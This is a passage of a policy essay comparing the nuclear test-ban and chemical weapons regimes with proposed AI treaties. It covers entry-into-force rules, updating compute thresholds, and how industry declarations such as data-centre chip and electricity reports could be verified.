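The figure for certified facilities comes from CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation* (2026). The gaps in the middle column are hard to fill because only the council can approve an inspection, only the Conference can elect the council, and the Conference first meets within 30 days after the treaty enters into force (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). Floyd can't send a team on his own authority. In November 2026 about 250 experts in Namibia rehearsed an inspection of a fictional suspected test. Africanews' *La Namibie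 accueille un exercice international contre les essais nucléaires* (2026) describes the rehearsal as only the third exercise of its kind in thirty years.

Such a team would have been useful in one recent case. Early in 2026 the United States alleged that China had set off a very small nuclear explosion at Lop Nur, its former test site, in June 2020. China denies it. In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), Daryl Kimball, the association's director, says that data from the CTBTO's stations and from civilian networks are inconclusive. The stations can detect an explosion of 500 tonnes of TNT or more anywhere on Earth, about a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb, but below that size a seismic record may not distinguish a nuclear test from a chemical blast or a small earthquake. Geologists with drills and radiation detectors might settle the question, but the council that could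 have sent them in 2020 did not exist, and they would find less evidence now.

Governments could fill part of this gap by agreement before the treaty is in force. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the American nuclear weapons agency, suggested that the United States, Russia and China observe one another's subcritical experiments, which use nuclear material but don't start a self-sustaining chain reaction. Visitors would bring radiation detectors to confirm that no such reaction occurred. Campaigners had asked for something similar in 2005, but some states called it premature. Kimball was still asking for it in October 2026, so voluntary access may not come easily once formal access has stalled.

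### Russia's withdrawal and the talk of testing

Russia signed the CTBT in 1996 and ratified it in 2000. In November 2023 Vladimir Putin signed a law withdrawing the ratification. The stated reason was parity with the United States, which has never ratified the treaty. Russia remained a signatory, kept its vote in the Commission and kept running its monitoring stations.

Russia hosts 32 of the network's 337 facilities, and the last of the 32 was certified in December 2023, about a month after Putin signed the law. Floyd told the newspaper Kommersant that he had visited that station in early 2026 and that Russia was still sending its data to Vienna (Chernenko, *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*). Russian experts also took part in the Namibia exercise. This is good evidence that technical cooperation can outlast a political break. But this cooperation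 demands little of Russia, which receives everybody else's data in return, so it doesn't prove that Russia would admit an inspection team.

A more serious challenge came in late October 2025, when President Trump accused Russia and China of testing and said he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis". The United States has not set off a nuclear explosion since 1992. Russia then threatened to resume testing, but its deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said it would do so only if Washington went first, AP reported. This promise is weaker than it sounds because each government accuses or suspects the other. In September 2026 Kimball told a Russian audience that Washington had taken no active steps to resume explosive testing that year, though he believed the White House was still exploring its options.

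Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's Executive Secretary, has data and access to ministers, but no organ that could judge the accusations or penalise a test. In a statement on 30 October 2025, he said that the network "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet" (Floyd, 2025). That was too strong. A year later he told Kommersant that the detection threshold was 500 tonnes and that the network would never register explosions with yields close to zero. In April 2026 he warned in New York that if one country tested, others would follow in a "spiral" that might never stop. He had argued against testing to Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, in Moscow, and to State Department officials, and he was hoping to meet Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state. In November he spoke of a domino effect.

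He also wants China, Russia and the United States to ratify together. This is sensible because none of the three wants to go first, but the 44-state rule would still require six more states to ratify, including Iran. At the Commission's session in November 2026, Iran's envoy, Reza Najafi, argued that American and Israeli attacks on Iran's nuclear sites could further delay entry into force, according to *Iran slams silence towards US attacks on its nuclear sites*, by the Iranian outlet Mehr News Agency.

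### Does the interim body help or hinder ratification?

Countries have conducted fewer than a dozen nuclear tests since the CTBT opened for signature, against more than 2,000 before. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. None of the three has signed the treaty, and no signatory has openly tested since signing. Supporters take this record as proof that the norm against testing works even though the treaty isn't in force.

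The norm against nuclear testing has some legal basis. Under the general law of treaties, a state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless it makes clear that it won't join. In September 2016 the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which are also the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, stated that a test explosion would defeat the CTBT's object and purpose. The Security Council took note of this statement in resolution 2310 (Arms Control Association, *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT*, 2026). But a signatory could end its obligation not to defeat the treaty's purpose by writing to the UN Secretary-General that it won't join, much as the United States did in 2002 with the treaty that created the International Criminal Court.

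The record is also less conclusive than it looks, because governments that planned to test had a good reason not to sign. Russia, the United States, Britain, France and China had all stopped testing before September 1996, though China stopped only that summer. Computer simulation and decades of test data had made further explosions less useful to them. The Commission's narrower achievement is probably that governments now have to assume they can't hide a test of ordinary size, and so would face political consequences for one.

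However, the interim arrangement may give signatories too little reason to ratify. They already receive the data, vote on the budget and put their nationals on the staff. If a state such as the United States or China ratified, the main change would be that, once the treaty was in force, it could request inspections elsewhere and would have to accept them at home. Russia's case supports this view. When it withdrew its ratification, it lost almost nothing in Vienna except, judging by the wording of Article XIV, a say in the biennial conference on ratification. A body that withheld data from non-ratifying states would give them more reason to ratify, but it would also lose the stations on their territory.

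I doubt that the Commission's success explains the missing nine, since the chronology is wrong.

India refused the treaty in 1996, before the Commission existed. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, when the network was barely begun and opponents were arguing that cheating could not be detected. A working network partly answers that argument. Complacency better explains why the other signatories have tolerated the delay than why India and the Senate refused the treaty, and it shows in the budget. Mayhew and Höfter report that some signatories want to hold back on maintenance because the stations are only provisional until entry into force. Others answer that neglect would cost far more later and that the data are already valuable. Meanwhile, some of the older stations are becoming obsolete.

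### Choosing a rule for an AI treaty

The drafters of an AI treaty would have to make the same choice, and it could greatly affect the treaty's chance of entering into force. Suppose that each state on a list has a 98 percent chance of ratifying, independently of the others. The chance that all of them ratify is about 90 percent for a list of five states and about 41 percent for a list of 44. For the longer list to reach 90 percent, each state would need about a 99.8 percent chance of ratifying.

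In practice, some states are less likely to ratify than others. Suppose a list of five includes the United States and China at 60 percent each and three others at 98 percent. The chance that all five ratify is about 34 percent, and adding 39 more countries at 98 percent would cut it to about 15 percent. A short list therefore helps, but it doesn't make the United States or China more likely to ratify. Governments also influence one another's decisions. If 44 states each had a 98 percent chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them would ratify is 41 percent if they decided independently and 98 percent if they acted as a block. This is the appeal of Floyd's idea that the big three should ratify together.

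A treaty can enter into force much more easily if it requires a set number of ratifications rather than ratification by every state on a list. Suppose each of 44 states has an independent 80 percent chance of ratifying, which is close to the share of Annex 2 states whose ratifications stand today. The chance that all 44 ratify is then about one in 18,000, while the chance that at least 30 do is about 98 percent. But a set number doesn't guarantee that the most important states join. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons needed 50 ratifications and entered into force in 2021. It has 75 parties, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026), and none of them has nuclear weapons. An AI treaty could likewise enter into force without the countries that train the largest models.

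The CWC avoided this partly because countries that stayed out faced a penalty. An AI treaty that entered into force after a set number of ratifications, regardless of which countries ratified, would need a similar penalty, such as a ban on selling advanced chips to non-members. The penalty would work only if the countries that make the chips and the machines for producing them were members.

A third possibility is to require ratification by states that together hold a given share of the world's computing power. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had a similar rule. It could enter into force only after 55 parties had ratified it, including industrialised countries responsible for 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States dropped out in 2001, the remaining countries could not reach 55 percent without Russia, which gained a veto. It ratified in late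 2004, a few months after the European Union agreed terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization.

A threshold based on shares of the world's computing power would also give some states a veto. A state could block entry into force if its share were larger than the percentage left over by the threshold. If the United States held 70 percent and China 15, figures chosen only for illustration, a threshold of 80 percent would require the United States but not China, and one of 90 percent would require both. Negotiators would choose the threshold to produce the vetoes they wanted, so they might as well name the countries. They would also have to agree on each state's share before any inspectorate existed to check it, and decide whether an American company's data centre in Abu Dhabi counts as American or Emirati. The negotiators of the CTBT had an easier task with Annex 2 because the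 IAEA had already published its tables of reactors.

States can also apply a treaty provisionally, accepting its obligations before it is formally in force for them. Syria did this with the CWC when it joined on 14 September 2013, under threat of American air strikes. The convention was due to bind it 30 days later, but Syria promised to apply it at once, and inspectors were in Damascus by 1 October. The CTBT has no such arrangement. Its signatories run the monitoring network provisionally, but none has agreed to provisional inspections.

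| Rule | Precedent | What it secures | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named list | CTBT, 44 states | No essential state is missing at the start | One state can hold up all the others for decades |
| Plain count | CWC, 65 states | An early start and pressure on latecomers | The states that matter most may stay out |
| Share of computing power | Kyoto Protocol, 55 percent of emissions | The treaty covers most of the activity | Governments dispute the figures, and large holders gain a veto |
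| Provisional application | Syria and the CWC, 2013 | Willing states begin at once | A state can stop by giving notice |

For an AI treaty, combining several rules looks better than relying on one. The treaty could require ratification by very few named states, perhaps only the United States and China, plus a modest number of others so that the two don't write the rules alone. It could also let signatories apply the inspection articles provisionally from the day they sign. An American president would still need Congress for some of this, because he could probably do only what existing law allows, and requiring private companies to admit foreign inspectors would likely take a new statute. But government-owned data centres could open to inspectors earlier, and both sides would learn whether the procedures work.

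Delay would also do more damage to an AI treaty than it has done to the CTBT, because nuclear explosions have not changed since 1996, while the computation needed to train a model of a given ability keeps falling. If it falls by a factor of three each year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, it would fall by a factor of 81 over the four years that the CWC took to enter into force. A limit of 10^25 FLOP written at signature would then have to drop to about 10^23 to stop the same model. The CTBTO's Preparatory Commission can only recommend changes to its list of monitoring stations, for the first Conference to adopt. If an AI commission had no more power than that, its limit would be far too high by the time the first Conference met. Its founding resolution would therefore need to let it revise the limit for states already applying the treaty.

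## Deciding what must be declared and keeping the list current

A secretariat can revise a limit only if the treaty defines what the limit applies to. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses two definitions. Under the first, whether a chemical is illegal depends on what its owner intends to do with it. The second consists of lists of chemicals with yearly tonnages, which determine what members must report.

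### A purpose test and three lists

Arms-control lawyers call the first definition the general purpose criterion. Under Article II, reproduced by the non-profit NTI, toxic chemicals and their precursors are chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that don't rely on toxicity, and law enforcement, including riot control. Inspectors can't observe intent, but they can check whether the size of a stockpile fits its stated purpose. A claim to keep fifty tonnes of sarin for medical research would fail, because no research programme could use that much.

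The criterion names no chemicals, so it covers poisons that nobody has invented yet as well as ordinary ones. Chlorine is on none of the convention's lists, but OPCW investigators treated its use against Syrian towns as use of a chemical weapon.

Members can disagree about what a permitted purpose includes. In 2002 Russian forces pumped a gas related to the drug fentanyl into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. Russia regarded this as law enforcement, a permitted purpose. The Conference did not decide until December 2021, over Russia's opposition, that spraying such drugs is inconsistent with law enforcement.

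If the treaty had only this criterion, the secretariat would have no defined set of items to count, since nearly every factory, farm and hospital holds something toxic. The negotiators therefore added the three Schedules and a residual class of other chemical plants.

| Class | Examples | Civil use | Yearly amount that triggers a declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas, ricin | Almost none | Nearly any, though research and medical laboratories making under 100 grams are exempt |
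| Schedule 2 | The incapacitating agent BZ; thiodiglycol, an ink solvent | Moderate | 1 kg of BZ, 100 kg of other listed toxic chemicals, 1 tonne of listed precursors |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Very large | 30 tonnes |
| Other plants | Unlisted organic chemicals | Most of the chemical industry | 200 tonnes per site, or 30 tonnes of one chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine |

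A chemical can be listed in this table and still be legal. Armies used phosgene in the First World War, but plastics makers now use it in large amounts, so Schedule 3 has a high declaration threshold and no ban. Schedule 1 is much stricter. A state may hold at most one tonne of these chemicals in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes.

The fourth class covers plants because their reactors and staff could switch to making more dangerous chemicals, as at a site that produces hundreds of tonnes of pesticide. The lower threshold applies to chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine because the classic nerve agents and mustard gas contain one or more of these elements.

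A chemist could easily evade a treaty that banned only listed chemicals by altering a molecule slightly. The Schedules reduce this problem by covering whole structural families of chemicals, but chemists can still look for poisons just outside a family. The general purpose criterion makes those poisons illegal too, although members have to declare a plant that makes them only if it falls into the residual class.

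### Adding the Novichok agents

Soviet chemists began developing the Novichok nerve agents in the 1970s, but the Convention's original Schedules listed none of them. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist from the programme, revealed its existence in the early 1990s and published chemical structures in a 2008 memoir. Before the 2013 review conference, the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board concluded that it had too little information to comment on whether the agents existed. Some governments probably knew more and kept quiet, because adding a poison to a public list also reveals which molecules are worth making.

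In March 2018 somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. OPCW laboratories confirmed the British finding that the poison was a Novichok agent. The attack breached the convention under the general purpose criterion, even though the agent was not yet listed.

An ordinary amendment to the convention must pass a special conference with no votes against it, and then every state that voted for it must ratify it. Changes to the Schedules follow a simpler procedure under Article XV, which the Federation of American Scientists has published online. The decision text published by the Government of Canada gives the first two dates below for the Novichok proposal by the United States, Canada and the Netherlands.

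| Step | Time limit | The Novichok proposal |
|---|---|---|
| A member sends the Director-General a proposal, which goes to all members | None for proposing; the Director-General must pass it on promptly | 16 October 2018 |
| The Director-General evaluates the consequences | 60 days from receipt | 14 December 2018, day 59 |
| The Executive Council recommends adoption or rejection | 90 days from receipt | 14 January 2019, day 90 |
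| Any member may object to the recommendation | 90 days from receiving it | Russia objected |
| If someone objects, the Conference decides | Its next session | 27 November 2019, day 407 |
| The change binds all members | 180 days after notice of approval, unless the members set another period | 7 June 2020, day 600 |

The change took just under 20 months from the proposal and 27 months from the attack. Without an objection, it would have taken at most about 360 days, so the objection added roughly eight months. The council couldn't agree on a separate Russian proposal in February 2019, but the Conference adopted a narrower version on the same day as the Western proposal. The Russian version added another Novichok agent and a group of carbamate nerve agents. These were the first additions to the Schedules since the convention took effect in 1997.

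Two features of this procedure are worth copying. Silence counts as consent, so a change doesn't need 193 governments to act. A member that objects can delay a change but can't veto it or opt out, because the Conference can decide by a two-thirds vote that binds every member. The weakness is that the process starts only when a member proposes a change, and here no member did until the agent had been used in an English city.

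The new list was soon out of date. In August 2020, less than eleven weeks after the change took effect, the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny was poisoned. The OPCW reported that the substance resembled two of the new entries but was not itself on the Schedules.

### The scientists and their AI report

The Scientific Advisory Board's 25 members report to the Director-General on scientific developments that could affect the convention. The board can recommend changes but can't make them. Fernando Arias, who was Director-General until July 2026, set up a temporary working group on AI. Its 15 members came from the board, universities and industry. They worked through 2025, meeting twice in The Hague and once in Shanghai.

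The group published sixteen recommendations in March in OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), several of them about the secretariat's own use of AI. The known warfare agents have thousands of possible relatives, which may be as lethal but fall outside the present controls. The group wants the secretariat to explore AI tools for mapping these relatives and for finding ways to make known agents from unlisted ingredients. That would let the OPCW find gaps in the Schedules before anyone exploited them, although the resulting catalogue would be very dangerous if it leaked.

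The report also cites an experiment in which researchers changed the settings of a commercial drug-discovery model, which then generated tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic. Making a compound is much harder than designing one, but a diplomatic procedure that adds a few chemical families in 600 days can't keep up with software that proposes candidates by the thousand. This strengthens the case for the general purpose criterion, which already applies to all of them.

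The group acknowledged that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI. It therefore recommended softer measures, such as keeping a current list of companies that sell AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, with special attention to those that don't check who their users are. The secretariat would try to make these companies aware of the risks and encourage them to adopt safeguards. It would also work with governments on a list of warning signs, such as unusual query patterns or sensitive queries made anonymously.

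The missing mandate matters most before anyone has made a chemical. A person who uses a model to design a nerve agent and then synthesises it breaks the same law as one who designed it on paper. But a file of molecular structures is not a toxic chemical, so the company whose software produced it has nothing to declare. Designing an agent with the intention of using it arguably counts as "developing" a weapon, which the convention forbids, but declarations and routine inspections would probably not reveal it.

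### What an AI treaty would list

In the drafts from people close to MIRI, what must be declared depends on the amount of computation used in training. Both the November 2025 agreement by Scher and colleagues and the treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP. They also forbid more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model, because dozens of models above the main limit are already in circulation and nobody can recall the copies. Governments would have to report runs above 10^22 FLOP before the runs started. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which borrowed from the CWC, had already proposed one threshold for a ban and another for regulation.

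The drafts' categories closely resemble the Schedules. Banned runs, those above 10^24 FLOP, correspond roughly to Schedule 1, and runs that governments must report correspond to Schedules 2 and 3. As a counterpart to the residual class of chemical plants, the drafts would require any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips to be in a monitored facility, whatever its use. An H100 does about 10^15 operations a second at the precision the drafts use for counting. Sixteen of them would reach the reporting threshold in about a week and the ban threshold in two years of continuous running.

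Scher and colleagues add a list of approved training techniques, the only ones developers could use above 10^22 FLOP. An unlisted chemical falls outside the CWC's Schedules, but an unlisted technique would be forbidden for large runs until the technical body approved it. The drawback is that harmless improvements would also have to wait for approval.

Neither draft has an exact equivalent of the general purpose criterion, but Article I comes closest. It forbids developing superintelligence "by any means", and the drafts define superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Like the chemical criterion, the ban covers methods that nobody has thought of. But a developer might build a dangerous system without meaning to, whereas someone who makes sarin for shells knows what it is for. The drafts therefore also forbid activities that "materially advance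 toward" superintelligence, which is much vaguer. It is also harder to prove that an AI meets the definition. A laboratory can establish that a sample is toxic, but nobody could safely test whether an AI can destroy humanity.

The AI drafts address this with a presumption that any developer who exceeds the training limits without permission was aiming for superintelligence. This makes the ban easier to enforce, but proving a breach of the general rule then depends on the list. The CWC's criterion applies independently of its lists and covers what they miss. The presumption in the AI drafts doesn't help with a run of 10^21 FLOP that uses a much better method, which is where a general rule would be most useful.

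An AI treaty could instead borrow the condition about types and quantities. A company that said it was training a model to read X-rays would have to show that its data, methods and amount of computation suited that purpose. A run that used 10^23 FLOP on text from across the internet would fail. Both drafts would allow exceptions for medical technology and self-driving cars, and this test would be a sensible way to police those exceptions. It would be of little use for general-purpose models, since almost any amount of computation is consistent with such a broad purpose.

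### Why a compute limit ages faster

Sarin is as poisonous now as in 1997, so a threshold for it needs little revision. A compute threshold weakens over time because the computation needed for a given level of AI ability falls threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues estimate from research by Ho and others. At that rate, it would fall almost threefold in the 360 days that an uncontested change to a Schedule can take, and about sixfold in the 600 days that the Novichok change took. After a little over four years, a developer could use less than 10^22 FLOP to train a model as capable as one that now takes 10^24, without having to report it.

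The limit on unmonitored clusters has the same problem. To keep giving the same protection, it would have to shrink from 16 H100s to about five after a year and a fifth of an H100 after four years, which an ordinary home computer could match. Avoiding inspections of people's homes is one of the drafters' main reasons for also restricting research on better training methods. The CWC, by contrast, leaves most chemical research alone.

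Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years' worth of average progress. Developers have also learned to get better results by letting a finished model compute for longer on each question, which a limit on training doesn't count. The drafters chose to limit computation, although they would have preferred to limit ability directly, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and once it is trained, the dangerous system may already exist.

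Both drafts respond to a sudden jump by letting the Director-General change the limits for thirty days without approval. Average progress would cut the computation needed by less than a tenth in that time, so the power is quick enough. But in the November draft, the change lapses unless the United States and China both approve it, and the old, higher limit returns. A developer whose run the change had stopped might need only to wait a month. Under the book's treaty, a majority of the council could keep the change, which is safer. Article III doesn't settle in either draft whether the Director-General could reissue the change.

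Outside emergencies, the technical body in the November draft would test new models and propose new limits, which either government could veto. MIRI describes a review conference every three years. After three years of average progress, a training run at the limit would be as effective as one 27 times larger was at the start.

A better design would apply the CWC's rule about silence to the limit itself. The limit could fall by a fixed factor every year unless the council voted to stop it, so deadlock would leave the rules tighter. The factor would be hard to choose. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, but their range ran from five months to fourteen. Over four years, the computation needed would fall about elevenfold at the slowest rate and nearly eight hundredfold at the fastest, so the council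 would still need regular test results to correct the formula.

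## Collecting and checking declarations from industry

A limit on chemicals or computation does nothing until companies report what they are doing. Under the CWC, a company reports to its own government, which reports to the OPCW in The Hague. Britain is a convenient example because its government has to tell Parliament every year how it collects these reports.

### From a British plant to The Hague

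Suppose a company in Yorkshire used five tonnes of thiodiglycol in 2024. Ink makers use this solvent, but it has also been used to make mustard gas. It is a Schedule 2 chemical, and five tonnes is well over the threshold, so its use must be declared.

The UK's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 requires companies, universities and individuals who work with certain toxic chemicals to give the government the information it requests and to admit OPCW inspectors, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). Ignoring a request without a good reason is an offence, and a deliberately false answer can lead to prison.

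Britain passed the law it needed to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention before it joined. Walker, who spent 35 years in the Foreign Office's arms-control research unit, writes in *Lessons from the Chemical Weapons Convention Negotiations and Implementation* (2024) that Britain normally doesn't ratify a treaty until Parliament has passed the powers to carry it out. Many other members joined before they had such laws, and the OPCW has had to help them draft legislation ever since. Its Director-General still reports on their progress every year, most recently in the *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025).

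The British National Authority is part of the energy department and deals with about 350 organisations a year. Other governments split the job between departments. In the United States, the State Department is the National Authority and the Commerce Department regulates companies under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2006).

The Yorkshire company files through a secure online database. The convention's Verification Annex specifies most of what a declaration must contain, so national forms cover much the same information. In the American Bureau of Industry and Security's *Schedule 2 forms*, a company identifies the site on one form, describes the plant on the next and reports on the chemical on a third. Extra sheets cover domestic sales, exports and imports, and plans for the coming year. The Yorkshire company would enter how much thiodiglycol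 it produced, processed or consumed, and for what purpose.

Companies declare less detail about less dangerous chemicals. A company declares its production of a Schedule 3 chemical only as a range, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes. The owner of a plant making unlisted organic chemicals doesn't have to name the chemicals. The American form for such plants is two pages long, and if nothing has changed, a company can just certify that, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

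| What Britain declared | Treaty deadline | Date Britain filed |
|---|---|---|
| Activities in 2024 | 90 days after the year ended (31 March 2025) | 18 March 2025 |
| Schedule 1 plans for 2026 | 90 days before the year began (2 October 2025) | 20 August 2025 |
| Schedule 2 and 3 plans for 2026 | 60 days before the year began (1 November 2025) | 23 September 2025 |

Companies have to file earlier than their governments. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Deadlines for Submission of Schedule 2 Declarations, Reports, and Amendments* sets 28 February as the American deadline for declaring past Schedule 2 activities. This gives the US government about a month to check and combine the forms.

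In 2025 British organisations made one filing for Schedule 1, nine for Schedule 2, none for Schedule 3 and 66 for other organic chemicals. They made another 253 about amounts too small to be declared individually, so most of the filings concerned small users and traders. The National Authority adds these amounts up into national totals, which the secretariat compares with what other countries report.

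### What the secretariat can check from its desk

At the end of 2024, members had declared 5,502 sites in 80 countries (OPCW, 2025). Of these, 28 were Schedule 1 facilities, 457 were Schedule 2 sites, 400 were Schedule 3 sites, and the other 4,617 were ordinary organic chemical plants.

The easiest thing to check is whether a declaration has arrived. By the deadline of 31 March 2026, 66 members had declared activities for 2025 and six more had reported none, according to OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). By the previous year's deadline, the figures were 69 and seven. Another 21 members with activities to declare for 2024 filed late, including Belgium by one day and Kuwait by 364 days.

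Members used to file late more often. OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025) counts 48 late filers for 2003 and 47 for 2007. In November 2007 the Executive Council asked everyone to file on time, and the secretariat began reminding members each year. The number of late filers changed little until the declarations for 2013, when it fell to 22. It reached a low of eight for 2018 and was back at 20 for 2023. The recent figures slightly understate late filing, since a member that sends one part of its declaration on time is counted as on time for all of it.

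A missing declaration is harder to interpret because the convention doesn't require members with nothing to declare to say so. By March 2026, 101 of the 193 members had filed something for 2024. Most of the other 92 probably have no declarable industry, but the secretariat has to guess from earlier years' filings. In 2024 it wrote to eight members that had declared activities for 2022 but sent nothing for 2023, to ask whether the activities had stopped or had continued without being reported.

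The same comparison works for single sites. If a plant planned to make 50 tonnes of a Schedule 2 chemical and later reports 500, the secretariat can ask why. National totals are less informative. British filings for organic chemical plants fell from 153 in 1998 to 66 in 2025, probably because plants closed, but the drop could also come from owners who stopped reporting. With a list of sites, the secretariat can ask about each one that disappeared, which it can't do from the totals alone.

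The OPCW's secretariat can check a country's declared trade in a chemical against its trading partners' declarations. If a German company sells triethanolamine, a Schedule 3 chemical common in cosmetics and cement, to a buyer in Brazil, the shipment should appear in both countries' declarations. The secretariat records a discrepancy when the two figures differ by more than the chemical's declaration threshold. With a threshold of 30 tonnes, it would record one if Germany declared 500 tonnes of exports to Brazil and Brazil declared 460 tonnes of imports from Germany.

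In their declarations for 2023, OPCW members reported 1,613 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals to one another. Of the 807 transfers above the threshold, 567, involving 89 countries, had declarations that didn't match. Heydenrych, in *New Perspectives on the Fight against Chemical Weapons*, writes that about 70 percent of import and export data "cannot be verified", which is probably the same figure (567 of 807). This overstates the problem, because the two governments can often explain a mismatch once they look into it. A ship may leave in December and arrive in January, or one customs service may count goods that only pass through a port. National Authorities discussed how to resolve such cases at their annual meeting in November 2024, which 128 members attended, according to a separate OPCW (2025) document.

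The greater problem is that so many innocent mismatches would hide a real diversion. If somebody diverted forty tonnes of a precursor on its way to a legitimate buyer, the resulting mismatch would look like the other 567.

Trade in Schedule 1 chemicals shows that matching the sender's and receiver's declarations can work. Members declared 29 such transfers for 2023, and in 28 of them both sides had notified the OPCW and declared the shipment. The small number of shipments helps, but both governments must also announce each one thirty days in advance. This lets them resolve misunderstandings before the goods move, whereas for the other Schedules they discover discrepancies a year later from the declared totals.

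Matching cannot find a factory that a government leaves out of its declaration, as Syria did. Desk checks also miss ordinary mistakes. Inspectors recommended adding information to the declaration after 108 of the 200 industrial inspections in 2024, and three plants turned out not to qualify for inspection because of declaration errors.

### Why the chemical industry agreed to this

Chemical companies needed to repair their reputation in the 1980s. A leak from a pesticide plant at Bhopal in India had killed thousands of people in 1984. Iraq was making mustard gas and nerve agents with Western equipment and ingredients, and early in 1989 the press reported that the West German company Imhausen-Chemie had helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta. A treaty with inspections offered respectable companies a way to show that they were not involved in making chemical weapons.

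The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members made about 90 percent of America's basic industrial chemicals, advised the American negotiators through most of the 1980s. Its European and Japanese counterparts advised their own countries' negotiators, and industry representatives met negotiators in Geneva to review the draft. In September 1989 Australia brought together officials from more than sixty countries and company representatives at a conference in Canberra, where the company representatives publicly backed a ban on chemical weapons.

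From 1988, more than a dozen governments also tested the rules through trial inspections, mostly at civilian chemical sites, and sent their findings to the Conference on Disarmament. The American trial took place in February 1989 at a plant in West Virginia owned by the Dutch company Akzo. The trials let companies see what inspectors would want before they had to accept them. They also showed that inspectors would have to look at equipment and records as well as quantities, because small measuring errors can hide large amounts of material. In a plant that handles 10,000 tonnes a year, an error of one percent is 100 tonnes, far more than a terrorist group would need and enough to be of military interest.

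Companies mainly feared losing trade secrets. An engineer who sees a plant's temperatures, catalysts and yields may learn what its owner took ten years to work out, and an inspector might come from a competitor's country. Companies also worried about paperwork, lost production time and bad publicity if an inspection went badly. In return for accepting inspections, they got one set of rules for all members, a say in writing them, and access to markets that the convention closes to non-members. In 1997 the American industry association told senators that staying out could cost the industry up to $600 million a year in sales. Opponents thought the figure was inflated, but it gave Republican senators a commercial reason to vote for a disarmament treaty.

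The Senate also attached a condition requiring the administration to certify every year whether the convention harms the legitimate business of chemical, biotechnology and pharmaceutical companies. Visual Compliance's *Impact of the Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention* quotes a notice asking those companies for evidence.

One view is that companies won too many concessions in return for their help. They wanted light reporting for ordinary plants, so the secretariat has declarations from 4,617 sites whose owners don't have to name what they make. Plants that produce only hydrocarbons or explosives don't declare at all. Sites report their output of Schedule 3 chemicals in ranges so wide that a site could double its production without changing its declaration. A government that wanted to hide a weapons programme would look first at the plants the secretariat knows least about.

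The defence is that a stricter treaty would have had fewer members or none. Walker writes that covering every relevant site was not practically or politically achievable, so negotiators added challenge inspections of any site under suspicion. The closest comparison is the failed talks on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, where American drug companies disliked the plan that the United States rejected in 2001. But biology is also harder to inspect, so the companies' opposition can't be the whole explanation. On balance the defence seems right, although the exemption from naming chemicals was a larger concession than necessary, because a company knows what it makes and could name its main product with very little work.

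### A yearly declaration for a data centre

The United States briefly tried something similar for AI. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report clusters of chips linked by fast networks if they could perform more than 10^20 operations a second, about the capacity of 100,000 Nvidia H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) takes the order as proof that such reporting is administratively feasible. That is a generous reading, since the order lasted fifteen months and the Commerce Department never finished its rule for regular reports in that time. Ansari also observes that the American, European and British approaches all rely on companies' own figures, with no independent way to check them.

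A treaty declaration could work better if someone other than the declarer also held a record of each entry. The table shows a draft declaration for an invented site with 10,000 H100s, using the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose.

| Field | Sample entry | Outside record to match |
|---|---|---|
| Owner and operator | A cloud company and its local subsidiary | Company register, land records |
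| Location and size | Two halls, 20-megawatt grid connection | Building permits, satellite images |
| Chips held, by model and serial number | 10,000 H100s | Sales records of the chip and server makers |
| Chips received, sold or scrapped | 2,000 received in May | Customs data, the other party's declaration |
| Electricity used each month | About 10 gigawatt-hours | The utility's meter readings |
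| Large customers | Any above a set number of chip-hours | Billing records, and the customer's own declaration |
| Training runs above 10^22 FLOP | Start, end, chips used, total FLOP | Weak: mostly the operator's own logs |
| Runs planned for next year | Purpose, size and start date | None until the run begins |

Electricity use would be a good check on the number of chips. An H100 with its share of servers, networking and cooling draws about 1.4 kilowatts, so 10,000 of them running all year would use about 123 gigawatt-hours. If the utility had billed the site for 200 gigawatt-hours, the extra 77 would be enough for some 6,300 undeclared chips. The secretariat would ask the site to explain the difference, which could have an innocent cause, such as a hall of ordinary servers.

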